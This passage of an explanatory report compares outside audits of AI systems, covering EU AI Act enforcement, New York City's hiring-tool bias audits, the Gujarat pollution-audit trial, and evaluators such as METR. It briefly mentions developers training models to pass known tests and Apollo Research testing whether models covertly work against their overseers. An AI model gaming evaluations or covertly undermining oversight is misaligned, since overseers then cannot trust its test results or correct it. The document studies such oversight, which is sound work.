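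The point about small companies is persuasive. The comparison with boilers is weaker, because boiler inspectors have well-established tests, while evaluators of AI models often have to invent theirs. Soder and Oueslati also cite Enron and Wirecard as evidence that companies shouldn't check themselves. But outside auditors approved both companies' accounts for years, so the scandals are better evidence that an outside auditor has to be independent in practice as well as formally.

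The Code does not fully settle what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator. In June 2026, nearly a year after the Code was published, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on these requirements.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has much stronger powers when it evaluates a model itself. It can do so if a provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it may ask for:

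- access through an API, the interface that lets other software query the model
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it

Evaluators can get white-box access, up to everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. This is useful because a provider that knew the test questions could train its model to pass the test.

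The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company under evaluation can object to an expert's independence but cannot choose a replacement.

If a model breaks the rules, the Commission can order changes, restrict the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

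### The position in late 2026

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. A system put on the market before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers without ever doing a conformity assessment.

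Late standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). The Commission hadn't yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

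Notified bodies are behind schedule too. In May 2026 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that procedures to designate them for AI might not start until early 2027. If that is right, there will be few of them at the end of 2026, and biometrics companies could struggle to get assessed in time. Without a full set of standards or specifications they can't assess themselves, so they would all need a notified body by December 2027.

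As a stopgap, the Digital Omnibus lets some notified bodies that already assess products assess high-risk AI as well, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules take effect.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Before that, it needed the companies' consent to examine their models. In May 2026, Agence Europe (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic hadn't yet agreed to do the same for its Mythos model.

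The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The other went to companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content.

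The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that developers needed to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. A request for information is an early step, well short of an evaluation or a fine.

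The Commission may also struggle to use its powers on many models at once. Just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Digital Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget process.

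## New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required employers to bring in an outside auditor for hiring tools since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect, whereas the European Union will let the makers of these tools assess their own products. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the New York law, no other jurisdiction had ever required bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law is therefore a useful early test of compulsory third-party audits, and so far the results have been poor.

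### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output". CIO Dive quotes the definition, which gives a score, a classification and a recommendation as examples. The employer must also use the output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. A tool that ranks applicants from their CVs clearly produces such an output, but whether the law covers it depends on what recruiters do with the ranking. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, recognises three cases:

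- the employer relies on the ranking alone
- it gives the ranking more weight than any other criterion
- it uses the ranking to overrule a conclusion it reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgment

An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates that it will use the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer only has to provide one if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

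The rule requires an auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment". According to National Law Review, people can't be the auditor if they helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, have an employment relationship with an employer that wants to use it, or have a significant financial interest in it. The law doesn't require specific training or a licence, and the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

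Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't define whether a violation is one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the total fine for ignoring it is unclear. For a single violation that lasts all year, the maximum is $547,500.

### The impact ratio

The audit consists mostly of calculating selection rates and impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. The auditor calculates both by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

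Suppose the hiring tool screens 2,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black | 600 | 150 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Asian | 390 | 78 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Native American | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.67 |

The ratio for Black applicants is just above 0.8, the usual warning threshold in American employment cases, and the ratio for Asian applicants is well below it. Native American applicants have the same ratio as Asian applicants, but theirs is much less reliable because advancing one more applicant would have raised it to 1.00 and advancing one fewer would have lowered it to 0.33. Advancing one more Asian applicant would barely change that group's ratio.

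A very small group can also distort the other groups' ratios, because each group's selection rate is divided by the highest one. If the tool had advanced four of the ten Native American applicants, their 40% rate would have been the highest. The ratio for white applicants would then have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75, even though the tool advanced the same share of them.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) allows an auditor to leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the number of applicants in the group, according to Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*. This avoids misleading figures, but the smallest minorities may never get a ratio. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers left out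 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Publishing a range of plausible values would have been more informative than omitting the ratios.

Applicants who don't state their race or sex cause a different problem, because the auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports only how many there were. Suppose 300 more applicants left the race question blank, and 100 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected. The true selection rate for Black applicants would be 150 out of 700, or 21.4%. If the rate for white applicants stayed at 30%, the ratio would be 0.71 instead of 0.83.

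In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They concluded that the missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. A published ratio of 0.83 is therefore weak evidence that a tool is unbiased, though the missing data doesn't prove that it is biased.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would look excellent, because every large group would have an impact ratio close to 1.00. The auditor doesn't have to test the tool's reliability either.

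The required audit doesn't cover age, disability or religion, although American law protects workers from discrimination on all three grounds. A tool that marked down everyone over 50 could therefore have perfect ratios for sex and race.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample. This suits a tool that sorts applicants into a better and a worse half, but recruiters working down a ranking may read only the first 50 of 2,000 names. Half of the women could score above the median, giving them a ratio of about 1.00, with no women in the top 50. Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the audits for relying on measures that don't match how employers use the tools.

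Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. But federal discrimination law still applies, and a ratio below 0.8 could help a regulator or a rejected applicant build a case. This gives employers a reason to hide bad results, since a federal lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law lets auditors exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the choice. The law also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

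### Who decides whether the law applies

Two employers can lease the same tool and have different duties. If one relies on the tool's score alone and the other tells recruiters to give the interview slightly more weight, only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs one, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. The EU's AI Act at least requires providers to record their reasons for claiming an exemption.

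Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the 46 public comments from the last round of rule-making. Vendors and hiring platforms generally called the draft too broad and onerous. Civil society groups expected employers to use the "substantially assist" test to declare themselves exempt and wanted the city to drop it, but the city kept it. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

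The final rule was narrower in some respects, but DCWP widened its definition of machine learning by dropping a condition about how developers refine a model. The wider definition makes little difference if employers can still say they don't rely on the technology enough for the law to apply.

The law puts duties only on employers, not on the companies that build the tools. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few developers are likely to be based in New York. American employment law also tends to focus on the employer, who does the hiring and firing.

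The employer has to produce an audit but often doesn't have the data for one. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, and many described difficulty getting data from vendors. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Some vendors worried about releasing proprietary or sensitive information, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made data harder to get.

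The interviews also raise doubts about some of the audits that went ahead. The rules prohibit guessing applicants' race or sex, but auditors said that people in the field still infer them from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. One auditor said that the guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". Some employers had used their own staff as auditors, reasoning that a different department counted as independent.

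These accounts come from people who agreed to talk, so they can't show how common each practice is. Most of the auditors still liked the law's aims, and several said it gave companies a reason to adopt wider practices for using AI and data responsibly. One compared the law to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the others.

### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits and notices. After the researchers checked the students' finds and emailed employers about anything missed, they counted 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

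The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a covered tool, or may have wrongly decided that the law doesn't apply. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it hasn't published. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which suggests that the law changed some behaviour without producing an audit.

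The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants. The search also missed any notices that employers send only to people who apply. But few ordinary applicants are likely to find a document that trained students couldn't find in half an hour.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though nobody outside the company knows why. The most likely reason so few published ratios are below 0.8 is that employers publish favorable audits and keep the others private. If so, the public audits make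 hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months, and found more audits, but for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all of that software uses AI or falls under the law, so the gap between the two figures overstates the number of missing audits. The researchers also saw employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. Because the city doesn't keep a public collection of audits, this makes it hard to check whether a tool has become fairer.

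*Null Compliance* recommends applying the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much the employer says it relies on the result. It also suggests that employers send their audits to one public repository in a standard format. Together, these changes would make a missing audit much easier to spot.

### The state's review of the city

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. But applicants rarely know that a tool has ranked them, and they can't tell whether the law covers it.

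In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Staff from the Comptroller's office had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

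The Comptroller also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP hadn't used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison provides no evidence about employers that published nothing.

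In the review, the Comptroller also concluded that DCWP may look for violations without waiting for a complaint but rarely does. This contradicts the earlier *Null Compliance*, which describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations proactively, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The department may therefore get better at checking published audits, but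 employers that publish nothing still face little risk of enforcement.

The law was still in force in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Several companies have predicted much tougher enforcement in 2026. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, forecasts more investigations and "real penalties". These forecasts often come from companies that sell compliance help, and they rest largely on the city's promises.

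Since January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and have prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way. New York City's law, by contrast, requires employers to measure one kind of discrimination but doesn't itself prohibit it.

### A fuller audit

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a way to examine how an organisation built a system and how well the system works. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, prefer "assurance" to "audit" because they associate audits with finding fault after a system is in use. They want an outside expert to begin assessing the system while it is still an idea and to return as the work progresses.

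The expert first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users, and members of the communities that the system affects. The interviews then follow the system from the original reason for building it, through data, modelling and testing, to monitoring after launch. Most people get a common set of questions about their responsibilities and what they would have done differently, followed by questions for their role. For the hiring tool, the expert could ask:

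- **managers**, which alternatives without AI they considered
- **developers**, why they believe their data have a causal link to what the tool predicts
- **the team that launches the tool**, how it works out who benefits and who is harmed
- **recruiters**, how they use the ranking to make a decision
- **applicants**, how they think the tool could affect them

The question for developers addresses a problem New York's audit doesn't cover. A tool trained on past hiring decisions may have learned whom managers tended to like, which isn't the same as who did the job well.

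The expert also collects the data, source code, models and documents, which would be close to white-box access. The team may tell an interviewer that it tested the tool on different groups of applicants, but the interviewer needs the test results to know whether the team tested it properly.

The evidence goes into a maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice for each topic: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Each topic gets one grade for process and another for outcome. For example, when the topic is the system's purpose, the process is lagging if the team never considered why it was building the system, basic if it did but left out something such as who the main users would be, and industry-leading if it also set goals in order of priority. The outcome is lagging if the system has no clear purpose or measurable goal, and industry-leading if people can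 realistically expect a net benefit in practice. Separate grades allow for cases where a careful process produces a useless tool, or the reverse.

The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The expert didn't have enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of basic expectations.
3. The system meets basic expectations, without evidence that it meets best practice.
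4. The system meets best practice.

The report also recommends improvements, based on the next level up in the matrix. The first grade is a particularly good idea because it gives auditors who can't get the vendor's data a way to report that, instead of having to guess applicants' gender.

One weakness is that the matrix gives every topic equal weight. This makes it easier to use the same method on different systems, but for a hiring tool, discrimination surely matters more than how well the software fits into office routines.

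Kim and colleagues tried their method on two systems at large organisations. One was a private company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had dropped after a poor reception in testing. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They learned that managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

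An impact ratio would not have revealed any of these problems. But the pilots tested only half of the method, because the researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. On the researchers' own scale, an expert who has only interviews should arguably report inadequate access. They also didn't interview anyone from the affected communities. They were testing a method they had designed themselves, partly from what they learned in the first pilot, and they describe the results as exploratory. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

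Six outside experts also assessed the framework after a short presentation. Most thought it was sound and usable by professionals, but one found it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some warned that different assessors could judge the same system differently.

A full assessment would also cost far more than a table of selection rates, since each pilot interview alone took one to two hours. Kim and colleagues suggest that an organisation with little money should have the assessment done at the start, when it can still drop a bad idea cheaply. They concede that companies currently have little incentive to pay for one. One of the experts, a lawyer at a large car company, couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it.

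## An experiment in Gujarat on who picks and pays the auditor

Employers in New York City choose and pay the people who audit their hiring tools, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice choose their own evaluators. Under this arrangement, called auditee-pays, an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, while one known for leniency may attract more clients. This can matter even without bribery, because an auditor can favour a client without noticing. The best evidence on how much the arrangement distorts real audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

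### Audits that cost less than the tests

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. Each factory in the study hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. The firm then reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

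The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A factory that filed no audit could have its water and electricity cut off.

The prices suggest that many auditors skipped the work. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for a report, and some people in the trade said one could cost as little as 10,000. Proper visits and laboratory tests at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

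### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, covering 2009 and 2010, at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 factories in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. **Assignment:** the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. **Payment:** the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
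3. **Re-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings from the same place soon afterwards.

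### False reports and real pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported far more readings within the legal limits than the re-checks found. These approximate figures, worked out from the paper's estimates, cover all the pollutants compared:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
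| **Falsely reported as within the limit** | **29%** | **5%** |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

In the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for soot and dust from boilers fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Auditors seem to have been writing down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Some of this continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of re-checks.

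Some audit firms worked in both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations under the new rules. This is the paper's most persuasive result, because it suggests that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution and were responding to their incentives, rather than that the new system attracted better auditors.

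Factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. Air pollution was slightly lower, but that could have been chance.

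The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits led factories to change their behavior when a penalty was likely. New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a low ratio brings no penalty under that law.

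The new system also didn't lead more factories to take part. Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the factories in each group filed no audit.

### Which change did the work?

The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new system got all four. The researchers thought the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still make up the readings. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, being lenient would still help them win clients.

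The evidence on pay for accuracy, which started a year after the other changes, is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but reported pollution under the old system showed no similar jump.

Italian mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched. The share of auditors who got a second term in the same town fell from 57% to 1%. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax.

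This suggests that taking the choice away from the audited party can help even without Gujarat's re-checks and bonuses. But the reform also brought in new auditors and set experience requirements for larger towns, and the study measured town finances rather than the accuracy of audits. Some of the people the reform constrained disliked it, and in 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

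Gujarat kept random assignment after the trial. Software has assigned auditors across the state since 2015 and factories pay a fixed cost, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules, though it left fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so it isn't clear how much choice owners will keep. A two-year trial can't rule out that auditors and re-checkers would eventually learn to collude.

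### When bond issuers started paying for their ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these grades. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies selling the bonds, in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The rise can't be explained by bonds in general becoming safer, because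 the study used Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, so S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. But Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees, which is hard to explain by better information alone. Payment by issuers could both bias an agency's ratings and improve its information, since an issuer that pays an agency may also tell it more.

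Evidence from more recent credit ratings is also mixed. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, paid by issuers, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, paid by investors. Fitch, also paid by issuers, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Who pays evidently matters less for credit ratings than it did for audits in Gujarat, perhaps because investors eventually find out which bonds default and can judge the agencies by their records.

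### Inspecting the auditors instead

The United States dealt with the problem differently in company accounting. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Until then, the profession had regulated itself and relied on peer review (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, 2020). The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and disciplines them (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees the board.

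American companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen argued that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The American system therefore has something like the third of Gujarat's changes but not the first two, although PCAOB inspectors review an auditor's work instead of repeating the audit.

Several studies suggest that inspection helps:

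- Gipper and colleagues used the fact that oversight reached different companies at different times. Once it applied, investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Trust isn't the same as accuracy, and two of the three researchers had ties to the PCAOB, as Leuz (2015) disclosed in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*.
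- *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments prohibit the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, and auditors whom it could inspect did better audits. Countries that refuse inspection may differ in other ways, though.
- DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, looked at audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. After inspectors reported more deficiencies in these audits, auditors issued more adverse opinions about their clients' controls.
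- *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* found better audits at small and midsize firms inspected every year than at those inspected every three years. Their clients also paid higher fees.

Most of the results in these studies suggest that inspection improves audits even when the client still pays. But none of the studies is a randomised trial, and none compares inspection with taking the choice of auditor away from the client. Auditors also complain that the deficiencies inspectors find are often just differences in professional judgment.

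In October 2026, PCAOB staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve in the 2025 inspections (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). The PCAOB is now changing how it inspects. Its new chairman plans to spend less effort on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). This would move it further from the Gujarat method, in which someone checked particular results.

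### What AI audits would need

Re-checks work only if a second person can measure the same thing. Some AI audits meet this condition easily. If an auditor keeps the applicant data and the version of the hiring tool she tested, someone else can recalculate the impact ratios and should get nearly the same numbers. A regulator could re-check a random fifth of such audits and pay auditors by their accuracy, much as in Gujarat.

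The risk of a frontier model is much harder to re-measure than smoke. A second team can show that the first overlooked a dangerous ability, but if neither team finds one, both may have missed it. A bonus for matching the re-check could make audits worse, because it would reward auditors for running the standard tests and ignoring unusual ones. Judgments about how well a company makes safety decisions are even harder to re-check. Auditors could still be assigned at random and paid centrally in these cases, but there would be less protection against careless ones.

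Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that auditors of general-purpose AI may come from a narrow group and may lack some of the skills an audit requires. Random assignment would achieve little if only three firms were available and two already worked for the developer. A random draw could also send a specialist in hiring bias to examine a model's knowledge of biology. A regulator would have to sort auditors by expertise first, which would make each pool smaller.

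The best argument for letting companies choose their auditors is that a private market could grow faster and offer a wider range of skills. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects this, but acknowledges that the hope of repeat business threatens auditors' independence. Familiarity with a client can also be useful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and the same would probably apply to a developer's code and internal procedures.

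Brundage and colleagues recommend milder protections, such as public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to a client. They also think publishing an audit's terms may help when the client pays for it. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's old system also had rules on rotation and certification, and auditors still made up readings. Such rules probably need to be backed by checks on the audits themselves.

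*Outsider Oversight* proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them, and some newer AI schemes would also change who pays. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat trial themselves, which a permanent scheme can't count on. It could instead use a levy like the PCAOB's. Public companies and brokers will pay the PCAOB $306 million for 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). That money pays for oversight, so an AI fund that also paid for audits would need to collect more for each company it covered. The fund would also need protection from pressure to cut its income, particularly if a few large developers supplied most of it. The SEC, which approves the PCAOB's fee each year, cut the total by 18.4% for 2026.

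## Outside evaluators working with the leading AI companies

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests the most capable AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models. A central fund to pay auditors would therefore change little for METR. But METR can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and the developer can set conditions on what it sees and publishes.

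Outside evaluation of AI models developed without any law requiring it. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations done in partnership with developers since March 2023, and three evaluations of Chinese models done without any company's involvement. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tests whether models covertly work against the people in charge of them. Some governments also have their own testing bodies.

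Outside evaluators do two different jobs. Buck, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing existing evidence, such as a company's report on its own risks. The two jobs need different skills, so a group that is good at one may not be good at the other.

### The companies' own thresholds

Developers publish safety frameworks in which they decide what counts as dangerous, setting capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, a company first tests whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

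The table summarises the main thresholds in the frameworks of Anthropic (February 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025). All three companies revise these documents from time to time.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, or helps expert teams make far worse ones | **High:** gives novices meaningful help with known threats. **Critical:** lets experts develop highly dangerous new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm |
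| Cyberattacks | No formal threshold | **High:** automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
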